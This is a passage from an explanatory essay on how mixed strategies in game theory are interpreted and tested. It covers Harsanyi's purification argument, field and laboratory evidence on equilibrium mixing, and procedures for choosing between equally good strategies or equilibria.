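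The method also fails for equilibria that rely on weakly dominated strategies, such as the monopolist's plan to start a price war if a newcomer enters his market. Suppose the random amounts are added to the payoffs at the game's three endings and are very occasionally large enough to make a newcomer enter. The monopolist will then almost always accept entry, so almost every newcomer will enter. The disturbed game therefore has no equilibrium near the original one.

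Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, found a failure in an economic model of support for the old. Each person lives for two periods. The young have two units of food, which they cannot store, and the old have none. A young person can give one unit to the current old person, hoping the next generation will do the same for her. Everyone would rather eat one unit in each period than two when young.

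Suppose each young person sees only whether the previous one gave. The obvious pure strategy is to give to someone who gave and refuse someone who didn't. The next generation can't tell whether a refusal was a punishment or selfishness, so it will refuse anyone who punishes. A young person would therefore rather give than punish, and the threat of punishment is not credible.

A mixed equilibrium avoids this difficulty. Suppose that eating nothing, one unit or two units in a period is worth 0, 2 or 3, and that each young person always gives if the previous one gave, and gives half the time if the previous one didn't. Someone who gives gets 2 now and 2 in old age, for a total of 4. Someone who keeps everything gets 3 now and has an even chance of 2 later, which also averages 4. She is therefore indifferent whatever the previous young person did, so she is willing to follow the rule.

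If each player also has a small private taste for generosity, her comparison between giving and keeping is the same whether or not the last person gave, because the next generation reacts only to what she does and not to what she saw. When she has a strict preference, she therefore makes the same choice in both cases. The same is true of the next generation, so her gift cannot improve her chance of receiving one. Giving lowers her payoff by 1 now and brings nothing later, and a small taste for generosity doesn't make up for that loss. Bhaskar shows that the mixed equilibria disappear and only the outcome with no gifts remains. The theorem doesn't apply because the original equilibrium is not regular. It requires a person to behave differently in two situations in which her payoffs are the same, and payoff differences cannot make her do that.

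It also matters whether the players' private signals are independent. In a 1982 example by Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal, two people play matching pennies after seeing related private signals that have no effect on payoffs. Two numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and player 1 sees the smaller and player 2 the larger. In equilibrium, player 1 must think that player 2 is equally likely to show heads or tails, whatever number she has seen. If she has seen 0.4, his number lies between 0.4 and 1, so he must show heads for half the numbers in that range. He must also show heads for half the numbers between 0.41 and 1, and therefore for half of those between 0.40 and 0.41. The same is true of every interval, however short, and no rule that assigns heads or tails to each number can meet this condition.

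Player 2 can come close by switching between heads and tails over very narrow bands of numbers. Results of this type are called *approximate purification*. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* shows that, under fairly weak conditions on what the players know, some pure strategy can replace any mixed one with hardly any effect on anyone's expected payoff. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed in 1993 that strong correlation between the payoff disturbances themselves can leave only one equilibrium where independent disturbances would preserve several.

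### Payoffs or the decision process?

In both the 1973 summary and the 1994 seminar, Harsanyi attributed the choice to changes in payoffs. At the seminar he said his result turns "almost all" Nash equilibria into "strict equilibria in pure strategies" of a game with "randomly fluctuating payoff functions". He did not explain in either place what makes the payoffs fluctuate. The inclinations in the worked example are a common way of picturing the fluctuations. It is natural to infer that these inclinations reflect the player's decision process, including her habits, her mood and the order in which she considers her options, but this goes beyond Harsanyi's wording.

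Van Damme summarised the same work differently at the seminar Kuhn and colleagues recorded. He credited Harsanyi with the view, which Aumann and Brandenburger also adopt, that a player's mixed strategy represents what her opponents believe she will do. Opponents in a disturbed game do hold such beliefs, but the beliefs do not explain what causes her to act as she does.

In Harsanyi's model, a player's inclination affects her payoffs, and the cut-off is the inclination at which A and B are equally good for her. If she used a different cut-off, she would sometimes choose the worse option. A mood that didn't affect her payoffs would give her no reason to keep to the equilibrium proportions.

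Some later theorists do use hidden details that don't affect payoffs. In Podczeck and Greinecker's *Purification and roulette wheels*, each player's private information contains what amounts to a random device, and its result determines her action. They also call this purification, although the player may still be indifferent between her strategies, in which case the result settles her choice without giving her a reason for it.

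In Reny and Robson's model, a player's strict preference comes from her private belief about whether her opponent will find out her strategy, rather than from a hidden payoff. How a player thinks about her opponent can therefore matter in its own right.

A decision process counts as one of Harsanyi's causes only if it changes the player's payoffs. If a player finds B slightly more trouble to work out, and dislikes the trouble, her payoff from B is lower and his model covers the case. His model doesn't cover her choice if she takes A only because it comes first on the list and would be just as happy with B.

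Harsanyi's later book with Selten deals mainly with a different problem, how to choose between several equilibria. Van Damme quotes its statement that game theory should show "what strategies rational players will follow". Harsanyi and Selten's method, the tracing procedure, is a calculation that every rational player would make in the same way, so it doesn't depend on anyone's private habits of thought.

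### Did the player face a tie at all?

In Harsanyi's model, the strategies tie in the simplified table, but the player herself is almost never indifferent between them. Savage's test with a small bonus could in principle distinguish indifference from a slight preference. When ε is 0.1, the player whose η is 0.5 prefers A by about 0.014. If her opponent's behaviour stays the same, she will switch to B for a bonus of 0.02 but not for a bonus of 0.01, which would be enough if she were indifferent.

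Only the player can observe η. If an economist infers it from the choice, the explanation is empty, because any choice can be explained by an inclination towards whatever the player took. Harsanyi had acknowledged this danger in 1966, when he wrote about payoffs that cover all motives by definition. His model is more informative about a large number of choices than about a single one, because it predicts their approximate proportions without requiring measurements of the inclinations. But the original mixed equilibrium predicts nearly the same proportions, so observing them would not show that hidden payoffs were the cause.

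Megiddo suggests that a player may have a secondary preference, which gives her a reason to choose only when her payoffs are exactly equal. In the coordination game, however, this would produce the mixed equilibrium only by luck. When player 2 chooses B two thirds of the time, everyone in player 1's role with a secondary preference for A would choose A, so the proportions would be right only if exactly a third of the people in that role had that preference. With payoff differences, the probability of B can move slightly away from 2/3 until the right number of players prefer each option. Secondary preferences don't allow this adjustment, because they have an effect only when the probability is exactly 2/3.

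Harsanyi's explanation therefore works only if the hidden difference is part of the payoffs, which means the player was not indifferent to begin with. In each disturbed game, the one exception is a player whose inclination is exactly at the cut-off. She still has two equally good options, and the model does not determine her choice, but the probability of meeting such a player is zero.

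## Do people behave as the theory of mixing predicts?

Equilibrium mixing has two testable consequences. A player's tied strategies should succeed about equally often over many rounds, and her choices should be serially independent, meaning that her earlier choices don't help anyone predict the next one.

People in laboratories often fail both tests. In a 1987 experiment by Barry O'Neill, 25 pairs of people played a simple card game 105 times, with a nickel for the winner of each round. In equilibrium, each player would choose the joker with probability 0.4. Walker and Wooders re-examined the results in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001). For 10 of the 50 players, the success rates of the joker and the other cards differed significantly, by a gap that chance would produce less than one time in twenty. Chance alone would give two or three such players. Walker and Wooders also found non-random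 sequences for 15 players, 13 of whom switched too often.

These players had little practice and little money at stake, so economists turned to professional athletes.

### Tennis serves

Walker and Wooders collected ten long men's matches, most of them finals of major tournaments. They treated each first serve as a game in which the server aims left or right while the receiver guesses a side. The payoff is the probability of winning the point. They gave an invented example, with the server's probabilities in the cells:

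| | Receiver guesses left | Receiver guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Serve left** | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| **Serve right** | 0.73 | 0.49 |

If the receiver guesses left two thirds of the time, the server wins 65% of points whether the serve goes left or right. The true probabilities depend on who is serving and from which side of the court, so each match contains four such games. The ten matches gave 40 of these games and 3,026 serves.

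Servers won 64% of points when they served left and 65% when they served right. The difference was statistically significant in only one of the 40 games, and chance alone would produce about two. However, the serves were not serially independent. Over all 40 games combined, servers changed direction too often for the sequence to be random, though less so than O'Neill's subjects did.

Ten matches are a small sample for the first of these tests. If the receivers in the example guessed left only half the time, servers would win 68.5% of points on the left and 61% on the right. Walker and Wooders calculated that their combined test would detect this error with a probability of only 0.58.

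### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in soccer is closer to a textbook game. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side before seeing where it goes. Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Timothy Groseclose studied 459 kicks from the French and Italian leagues in *Testing Mixed-Strategy Equilibria When Players Are Heterogeneous* (2002). Most kickers appeared only a few times, so the paper concentrates on predictions that hold across many pairs of players. As predicted, kickers chose the centre more often than goalkeepers did. Among the 27 kickers with at least five kicks, five had success rates that differed between directions at the 10% level, when chance would produce about three. The choices showed no serial dependence. Coloma's *Penalty Kicks in Soccer* (2007) analysed the same kicks with a different statistical method and found similar results.

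Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, gathered 1,417 kicks, mostly from the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. A kicker's natural side is the one that suits his stronger foot. The kickers scored at these rates:

| | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to kicker's natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kick to weaker side** | 58.3% | 95.0% |
| **Kick to natural side** | 92.9% | 69.9% |

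With these payoffs, kickers should choose their natural side 61.5% of the time and goalkeepers should go there 58.0% of the time. The actual figures were 60.0% and 57.7%.

Palacios-Huerta then tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each faced at least 30 penalties. Success rates differed significantly between sides for three of the 42 players, and serial independence was rejected for two. Chance alone would produce about two rejections in each test. The individual records are short, though. One kicker scored 93% of the time on his weaker side and 69% on his natural side, but with only 40 kicks the difference wasn't significant at the 5% level.

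Most kickers also faced a different goalkeeper each time, and the right mixture may depend on the goalkeeper. *Heterogeneity in Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* shows that treating different opponents as identical can make players who are in equilibrium appear not to be. In *Testing mixed strategies in the field*, Sentana (2025) avoided this problem by having junior players take repeated penalties against the same opponents. The results were broadly consistent with equilibrium.

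### Larger samples and finer categories

Hsu, Huang and Tang, in a 2007 comment on Walker and Wooders, examined more tennis matches, including women's and junior matches. They found equal win rates and no serial dependence. Studies with much larger samples have since complicated both results.

Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, used ball-tracking data on 465,262 serves from more than 3,000 matches. Their test has a random element, so they ran it 10,000 times. It rejected equal win rates at the 5% level in only one run for men's first serves, but in 45% of runs for women's first serves. Win rates in women's matches fitted equilibrium when the receiver ranked above the median, but clearly did not when she ranked below it. Both men's and women's serves were serially correlated, but the correlation was weaker among higher-ranked men.

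Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, found less support for the theory among the best male players. They added a third direction, a serve aimed at the receiver's body, and analysed the whole service game instead of a single point. They also let a serve's chance of success depend on the direction of previous serves, since repeating a direction may help both the server and the receiver. For most of the elite players they studied, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic, the three directions did not give the same chance of winning.

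Anderson and colleagues estimate that the best sequence of serves would raise Nadal's chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%. That estimate assumes Djokovic would not adapt, but he eventually would, because the recommended serves are predictable. Small advantages on each point also add up over a game, so a server who wins 55% of points instead of 50% wins about 62% of service games. The players' choices were nearly optimal given the beliefs that best explain them, but those beliefs about which serves worked were wrong. This supports the idea that players act on their beliefs about each other but weakens the claim that those beliefs are in equilibrium.

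*Minimax Under Pressure* (2025) separates critical points, such as those on which the server could lose the game, from ordinary ones. For ten of the best servers in men's tennis, it rejects the combined hypothesis that all directions succeed equally often and that pressure doesn't affect how often a player uses each one. Without this separation, most of the significant results disappear. John Isner, for example, used his strong wide serve from the left side of the court more often on critical points. Saving a strong serve for critical points could be sensible if opponents learn to return a serve they see often, but in that case it is a mistake to analyse each point as a separate game.

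Professionals in other sports also depart from the theory. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax* (2009), examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too rarely, and both switched between options more often than they would have if choosing at random.

### What equal success rates leave open

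Equal win rates for a server are evidence that the receiver is guessing in the right proportions. They don't show how the server chooses a direction, since against such a receiver he would win just as often by alternating or always serving left. Walker and Wooders couldn't observe the receivers' guesses, so they couldn't test the servers' proportions in the same way. Palacios-Huerta could observe both players' choices and so test both players' proportions.

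Even equal success rates on both sides have several possible explanations. Players might randomise on purpose, follow moods that their opponents can't see, or act on slight private preferences of the kind Harsanyi described. Individual records are more useful for testing the population reading, in which no individual mixes. That reading doesn't describe Palacios-Huerta's 22 kickers, who all used both sides.

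People who try to produce a random sequence in their heads tend to switch too often. The tennis players did too, which suggests that they weren't using anything like a coin to randomize. But if repeating a serve changes its chance of success, as Anderson and colleagues suppose, some serial correlation between serves is compatible with equilibrium.

In *Equilibrium or Simple Rule at Wimbledon*, Tang, Hsu and Huang (2004) studied tennis serves that passed all of Walker and Wooders's tests. They considered simple rules in which a serve depends on earlier serves, their outcomes, or how long the match has lasted. Some of these rules outperformed the equilibrium hypothesis for a significant number of top players.

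### When only one player's payoff changes

An experimenter can set the payoffs, and so can test something that is hard to check on a tennis court: whether a change in player 1's payoffs moves only player 2's mixture, as equilibrium requires. Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested this in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (2001). Their subjects played a version of matching pennies once, for these payoffs in cents:

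| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

In two other treatments, player 1's payoff from Top and Left was 320 or 44 instead of 80. Nothing else changed.

| Player 1's payoff from Top and Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
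| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

People in player 1's role went for the large prize and avoided the small one instead of mixing evenly. Economists call this the own-payoff effect.

The people in player 2's role chose Left and Right in close to the equilibrium proportions, even though one option was much better than the other. Because 96% of their opponents chose Top, Right paid about 78 cents on average and Left about 42.

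The own-payoff effect is strong evidence against the idea that people choose their probabilities to keep an opponent indifferent. It is less clearly evidence against Harsanyi's model, which predicts the mixed-equilibrium proportions only when the private payoffs are small. Suppose that in the 320-cent game each player has a private payoff for one of her options, equally likely to be anywhere from −26 to 26 cents. In equilibrium, 16% of players in player 2's role would then choose Left, as observed, and 72% of those in player 1's role would choose Top. Private payoffs of this size would explain part of the effect, but not all of it, because 96% of those in player 1's role actually chose Top.

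Jack Ochs had found a smaller effect of the same kind in 1995, in games that people played dozens of times. His result weakens one possible defense of the population reading, that people who play once have no chance to learn. Professional experience may not help much either. In 2008, Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that professional soccer players mixed well in abstract laboratory games, but Levitt, John List and David Reiley could not replicate the result.

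### A simple game that standard models get wrong

Wolff (2023), in *Heuristic Centered-Belief Players*, describes a game where the theory can't be corrected simply by assuming that people are drawn towards higher payoffs, as the own-payoff effect might suggest. Two people each choose 27, 30 or 33, and each receives the amount she chose only if the other person chose a different one. Wolff's main version had 168 participants. The last column below gives the average payoff of each choice against the observed shares.

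| Choice | Equilibrium share | Observed share | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 26% | 31% | 18.6 |
| 30 | 34% | 21% | 23.7 |
| 33 | 40% | 48% | 17.2 |

In the only equilibrium where both players use the same mixture, all three choices are equally good. In practice, the middle amount was clearly the best choice, but people chose it least often. Wolff ran 18 versions of the game, and in every one people chose the second-highest amount less often than they would in equilibrium.

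The popular alternatives to equilibrium don't predict this pattern. They include models in which people make mistakes less often the more they would lose by them, and models in which people think only a few steps ahead. In most of these models, as in equilibrium, more people should choose larger amounts than smaller ones. A model that combines mistakes with limited reasoning accounts for the behavior of about half of the individuals but usually fails to predict the overall pattern.

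Wolff also asked participants what they expected others to do. About a quarter thought the middle amount was the most likely choice and the other two roughly equally likely. These people chose 27 particularly often, and without them the share of participants choosing each amount would rise with the amount. Only about a tenth of participants held beliefs that would have led them to the choice that was actually best.

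These results weaken the case for interpreting a mixture as the players' shared, accurate beliefs about each other, at least for strangers who meet once. They also show that averages can mislead, because the share choosing each strategy combines people who reason in different ways, and a mixing rule that fits the average need not describe any of them.

### Asking the same question again

In all these games, a person might vary her choices to avoid being predictable. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva studied choices without an opponent in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017). They asked people to choose between two lotteries, and later repeated the questions. Most people changed some of their answers. Their tastes might have shifted, or they might have forgotten their earlier choices.

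Agranov and Ortoleva also asked some questions three times in a row, after telling people that the questions would be repeated. About seven in ten people still gave different answers to the same question at least once, mainly when neither lottery was clearly better. Forgetting can't explain this, and tastes are unlikely to change so much within a few seconds. Some people even paid a small fee to let a coin decide.

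This is some of the best evidence that people randomise deliberately, but it doesn't support the standard account of mixing. A person who maximises expected payoff may switch between tied lotteries, but she would never pay for a coin flip to choose between them. Someone who does pay prefers the mixture to either lottery, perhaps because she is unsure what she wants and would like to hedge. Her reason for randomising doesn't involve an opponent, so it gives her no reason to choose the proportions that would make an opponent indifferent.

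## Can a theory of rationality pick one of several equally good strategies?

Someone who pays for a coin flip faces a decision that her reasons don't settle. *Picking and Choosing* (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes such decisions from ordinary choices. Choosing means making a selection "determined by the differences in one's preferences", a definition that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in a short tribute to the paper. A person picks when her preferences don't favor any option.

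The traditional example is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey midway between two equal piles of hay. If it cannot move without a reason to prefer one pile, it starves. A rational donkey that maximises expected payoff eats, because starving is a third option and is worse than either pile, but the theory does not determine which pile it eats from.

Picking is common even though truly identical options are rare. *Normal Rationality*, Pettigrew's review of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, explains that a shopper may not know how two cans of soup differ, or may not care. She can avoid dithering by making a second-order decision, such as always taking the left-hand can. Avoiding dithering is a reason to have some rule, but always taking the right-hand can would work just as well, so she has to pick the rule. Her habit would also mislead anyone who tried to infer her preferences from her purchases.

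Some second-order decisions rest on a substantive reason. When the evidence for and against a defendant is balanced, courts acquit, because society would rather free a guilty person than convict an innocent one. But a game theorist would include that concern in the payoffs, and acquittal and conviction would then no longer be tied.

According to *The Concept of Picking*, an agent whose reasons have run out must rely on a causal process unrelated to reasons, and picking in this way needs a different kind of justification from choosing. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) discusses hard cases where reasons run out and yet it seems wrong to pick arbitrarily. The choice between two careers may be such a case. Exact indifference is less troubling, because the player cannot go wrong by her own standards.

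### Harsanyi and Selten's single solution

A shopper can just pick a can of soup because nobody else needs to predict which one she will take. In a game, each player's best reply depends on what she expects the others to do. Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, therefore added postulates about rational expectations to those about rational behaviour, aiming to give every game a determinate solution. Two decades later, Harsanyi and Selten proposed a full procedure for selecting one equilibrium in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*.

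Van Damme traces their theory to three requirements. It must recommend exactly one strategy, possibly mixed, to each player. No player should be able to gain by departing from the recommendation. The solution must depend only on the game's mathematical structure, not on the setting in which people play it.

The last requirement has drawbacks. Suppose two players get 1 each if they both choose A or both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The game's structure doesn't distinguish A from B, so each player must choose them with equal probability, and they fail to coordinate half the time. In the earlier version of Battle of the Sexes, player 1 gets 2 if both choose B, 1 if both choose A, and 2/3 on average in the mixed equilibrium. Suppose player 2 sees player 1 turn down a safe payoff of 1.5 to play this game. It would be natural to infer that player 1 is aiming for B, but Harsanyi and Selten still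 require the mixed equilibrium, so player 2 has to conclude that player 1 made a mistake.

They usually give each strategy the same probability when a player is indifferent between several, and they call this even mixture the centroid. They replace any set of clones with its centroid, and do the same with strategies that always give the player herself equal payoffs, even if other players care which one she uses. In the earlier game where player 1's payoffs from Top and Bottom are the same in each column, she would therefore play each row half the time, which leads player 2 to choose the column that is worse for player 1. Equal weights treat her strategies impartially, but they don't give her a reason to use either one.

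### Tracing expectations to an equilibrium

Harsanyi and Selten decide between two equilibria by starting with a prior, a provisional set of beliefs about what each player will do. In the earlier game, both players get 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Player 1 assumes that player 2 already knows the solution, and she thinks the solution is A with probability z. Her best choice is then A if 2z is greater than 1 − z, that is, if z is above 1/3. Player 2 doesn't know z and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so he expects her to choose A with probability 2/3. She forms the same prior about him.

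The linear tracing procedure then moves gradually from the prior to the actual game. At stage t, a player's payoff from a strategy is

t × (payoff against the opponent's current plan) + (1 − t) × (payoff against the prior).

At t = 0, only the prior matters. A has an expected payoff of 4/3 and B has 1/3, so both players plan to choose A. As t rises to 1, these plans become even better, and the procedure ends with both players choosing A.

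Under a different prior, in which each player expects the other to choose A with probability exactly 1/3, both strategies are worth 2/3 at t = 0, so every plan is a best reply. For any t above 0, the prior contributes equally to both strategies' payoffs, so the equilibria are those of the original game: both players choose A, both choose B, or each chooses A with probability 1/3. All three can be followed back to t = 0, so the linear procedure cannot select one.

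Harsanyi and Selten designed the logarithmic tracing procedure for such cases. If a player chooses A with probability p, they add

ε(1 − t)α[ln p + ln(1 − p)]

to her payoff, where ε is a small positive number and α is the largest difference that her own choice can make to her payoff, which is 2 here. The logarithms penalise probabilities close to 0 or 1. At t = 0 the expected payoffs are tied, so only the penalty matters, and each player minimises it by choosing A half the time. Against an opponent who does that, A is better than B, and both probabilities of A start to rise. With ε at 0.1, they rise as follows:

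| Stage, t | Each player's probability of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.17 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 0.51 | 0.90 |
| 0.91 | 0.99 |

For any positive ε, the path ends with both players choosing A. The even starting point settles the tie because it lies on A's side of 1/3. That starting point depends on the shape of the penalty, not on the players' preferences.

The logarithmic procedure always selects an equilibrium, but it may select one where strategies have equal payoffs. Suppose the prior is that player 1 will certainly choose B and player 2 is equally likely to choose A or B. Player 1 then plans to choose A, and player 2 plans to choose B. Both want to switch at exactly t = 1/3. If player 1 switched first, both would end up at B, and if player 2 switched first, both would end up at A. Van Damme shows for an equivalent case that the logarithmic procedure leads to the mixed equilibrium,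 where both players are again indifferent between A and B.

Mixed solutions are also common in practice. *General Social Agents* (2025) used a slightly modified version of Harsanyi and Selten's method to select one symmetric equilibrium for each of 1,487 games. In 41% of them the selected equilibrium was mixed, so a player who accepted it would still have several best replies.

### Disagreement about the selection

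Suppose we add 3 to each player's payoff whenever the other player chooses B:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 3 | 4, 4 |

Neither player can affect her own bonus, so the difference in payoff between A and B is the same as before for any belief about the opponent. Tracing therefore still leads to A. But both players would now be better off if they both chose B. This is a version of the stag hunt, a standard game about trust. Harsanyi and Selten recommend B because they rank the players' shared interest above the result of tracing.

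Harsanyi and Selten's arguments for this ranking do not fully convince van Damme. Aumann pointed out in 1990 that talking beforehand would not help the players reach the better equilibrium. Each player gains if the other chooses B, whatever she intends to do herself, so she would promise to choose B in any case, and the other player learns nothing from her promise. Harsanyi and Selten concede in their postscript that anyone who thinks rational players should reach the better equilibrium has to build that into the definition of rationality.

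The choice of procedure also affects the answer. Dong and Zhang (2026), in *Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games*, follow a different path that starts with every strategy equally likely and gradually gives the payoffs more weight relative to a logarithmic term. For two players who get nothing unless they match, the path leads to the outcome with the largest sum of the square roots of their payoffs. In the original game with payoffs of 2 and 1, this is again A. But suppose matching on A pays one player 16 and the other 1, while matching on B pays each of them 5. The sums are 5 for A and about 4.47 for B, so their path leads to A. Harsanyi and Selten's standard for comparing the risk of two such equilibria uses the product of what the players would lose by deviating, which is 16 for A and 25 for B, so it favours B.

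A player probably cannot know which of these calculations her opponent would use. A unique solution coordinates the players' expectations only if both already accept the same theory.

### Models of how a player decides

Other theorists specify the procedure a player follows and then ask what happens when everyone follows it. In *Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1998) consider a newcomer to a town who tries each route to work once and then sticks with the one that went best. In their model, a player tries each strategy once, each time against a new opponent, and adopts the one with the highest payoff. If several strategies tie, she chooses each with equal probability. Play is in a sampling equilibrium when the probability that a newcomer adopts each strategy equals the share of the population already using it.

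In the game with payoffs of 2 and 1, let a be the share of people who choose A. A newcomer adopts A if her trial of A meets another A player, which has probability a. She gets zero from both trials with probability a(1 − a), and half of those ties go to A. The share of newcomers who adopt A is therefore

a + a(1 − a)/2.

This equals a only if a is 0 or 1, so the mixed equilibrium disappears. For any share in between, newcomers adopt A more often than the existing population does. The tie-breaking rule alone causes this result. If newcomers always took B after two zeros, they would adopt A with probability exactly a, and every share would be an equilibrium.

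Droste, Kosfeld and Voorneveld (1998), in *Regret Equilibria in Games*, proposed a rule that theorists now usually call best-reply matching. A player uses each strategy with the probability that it will be a best reply to her opponent's move. If several strategies are best replies to the same move, they share that move's probability equally. She considers how often a strategy would be best, but not by how much. Suppose her opponent is equally likely to make any of three moves. One strategy pays 1, 2 and 3 against them, and another pays 3.1, 1.1 and 2.1. The first is best against two of the three moves, so she uses it two thirds of the time, although its average payoff is lower.

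In the coordination game, A is the best reply to A, and B is the best reply to B. Each player therefore copies the other's probabilities, and any probability of A is an equilibrium if both players use it. The larger payoff at A does not affect this result.

Logit response takes the size of payoffs into account. The probability of a strategy is proportional to

exp(λ × expected payoff),

where λ is a constant that is zero or positive. At λ = 0 every strategy is equally likely, and as λ rises the player concentrates more on the better ones. Learning algorithms often use the same formula under the name softmax. Strategies with equal payoffs always get equal probabilities, whatever λ is.

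The predictions for the coordination game are:

| Theory | Probability of A in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0, 1/3 or 1 |
| Sampling each strategy once | 0 or 1 |
| Best-reply matching | Any value, the same for both players |
| Logit response, λ = 1 | 0.80 |
| Logit response, λ = 2 | 0.98 |

When λ is above about 3.1, logit response also has equilibria in which players mostly choose B, so it doesn't always predict a single equilibrium either.

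Taking larger samples brings players closer to Nash equilibrium, but it need not remove the effect of chance on ties. Osborne and Rubinstein give this example, which shows one player's payoffs:

| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If opponents play Middle and Bottom equally often, all three strategies have an expected payoff of 1, however often those opponents play Top. Nash equilibrium therefore allows any probability of Top. A player who samples each strategy and picks the one with the highest average always gets exactly 1 from Top, while sampling error makes her averages from Middle and Bottom each about as likely to be above 1 as below it. Top comes out best only when both averages are below 1, so the probability that she chooses this safe strategy approaches 1/4 as the samples grow, which is less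 than the 1/3 it would get from an even split.

Osborne and Rubinstein also prove that no procedure of this kind can reproduce Nash equilibrium in every game. Their proof uses two games, again with one player's payoffs:

| First game | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 0 |

| Second game | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 1 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, the only Nash equilibrium where both players use the same strategy has both choosing a. In the second, it has both choosing b. At each equilibrium, a player would get a payoff of 1 from either strategy. A procedure that considers only her own payoffs must therefore treat the two games alike, but the equilibrium requires a in the first and b in the second. In the first game, if she played b with any positive probability, her opponent would strictly prefer a. Which of her equally good strategies she plays in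 equilibrium therefore depends on how they affect her opponent's incentives.

### Whether duplicates should count

Brandl and Brandt accept that rationality does not decide between equally good strategies. Under their clone axiom, one of the three that lead to Nash equilibrium, duplicating a strategy never changes the probabilities of the others.

*Narrow Bracketing and Risk in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the idea that a person who plays chess and poker on the same evening can decide how to play each game separately. Its main axiom, narrow bracketing, requires that when people play two unrelated games and add up the payoffs, playing a solution of each game independently is a solution of the combined game. A second axiom requires players to be at least as likely to choose a strategy with a higher expected payoff as one with a lower expected payoff.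 Only Nash equilibrium, logit response and some narrower versions of these satisfy both axioms.

The logit formula uses an exponential because, across independent decisions, adding payoff differences multiplies the odds, and exponential functions are the ones that turn sums into products. Suppose a player is three times as likely to choose one option as another when its payoff is higher by 1. In two such independent decisions, she is nine times as likely to choose both better options as both worse ones, and the combined difference in payoff is 2.

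Narrow bracketing also excludes some plausible ways to select an equilibrium. It rules out preferring equilibria with as little randomness as possible, because two people playing two separate games of matching pennies could each use one coin toss for both games, which involves less randomness than tossing twice but links unrelated decisions. It also rules out the method of discarding any equilibrium that is worse for everyone than some other equilibrium, because players can sometimes both gain by giving way in the game that matters less to them, even when neither game on its own has an equilibrium that is better for both.

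Nash equilibrium satisfies the axioms of both papers, but logit response violates the one about clones. Suppose A and B are tied, so that logit response gives each a probability of 1/2. If we add A′, a clone of A, all three strategies have the same expected payoff, so each gets 1/3. B's probability falls because A is listed twice. Under Brandl and Brandt's axiom, B would keep its probability of 1/2, and the player could divide the other half between A and A′ as she liked.

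Raising λ doesn't reduce this effect, because λ doesn't change the relative probabilities of strategies with equal payoffs. If A and B are not tied, adding a clone of A raises the odds of playing A or its clone rather than B by as much as increasing A's payoff by (ln 2)/λ would. That payoff increase shrinks as λ grows.

A clone can also change what the opponent does. In ordinary matching pennies with λ = 1, both players show heads half the time. If player 1 has two identical ways of showing heads, she shows heads about 59% of the time, and player 2 responds by showing heads 41% of the time. In the Nash equilibrium, both players still show heads half the time.

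Duplicating a strategy also changes the probabilities under the other procedures. When A, A′ and B are always equally good, best-reply matching gives each a probability of 1/3, as logit response does. In one of Osborne and Rubinstein's games with sampling, two strategies each have probability 1/2. Duplicating one of them lowers the other's probability to 0.38, because the duplicated strategy gets two chances at a lucky trial.

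Which treatment is better depends on whether the probabilities represent a player's reasons or the process by which she picks. The clone axiom is hard to reject in a theory of reasons. If a commuter is indifferent between driving and taking the bus, painting half the buses a different colour gives her no reason to drive less. But a theory of picking has to describe the process, and in many processes the number of copies matters. For example, a shopper who takes the first can she sees is more likely to end up with a brand that fills two thirds of the shelf.

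### Labels and focal points

Coordination games give players a reason to attend to details beyond the payoffs. *Hidden Symmetries and Focal Points* (Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics, 2008) describes players who ask separate consultants for advice about a game they have never seen. Each player must choose one of four objects, and both get $12 if they choose the same one. If the objects look alike, a consultant can't tell whether another consultant's "object A" is the same as her own. She has to treat all four equally, so two players match only a quarter of the time and have an expected payoff of $3 each.

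Now suppose one object looks different from the other three but still pays $12. Both consultants can identify it, and if both recommend it, the players are certain to match. Neither player needs to prefer that object or have seen one like it before.

A difference in payoff can serve the same purpose, even if it makes the odd object less valuable. If the odd object pays only $11, both players should still choose it. If they avoided it, they would have to guess among three identical objects and would expect $4 each. The odd object is the better recommendation as long as it pays more than $4.

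Being identifiable isn't enough to single out the odd object, because always avoiding it and choosing among the other three with equal probability is also an equilibrium that treats identical objects equally. To exclude this equilibrium, Alós-Ferrer and Kuzmics assume that players share a "meta-norm", a general rule for choosing among such recommendations. Here, the rule would be to take the recommendation that is best for everybody.

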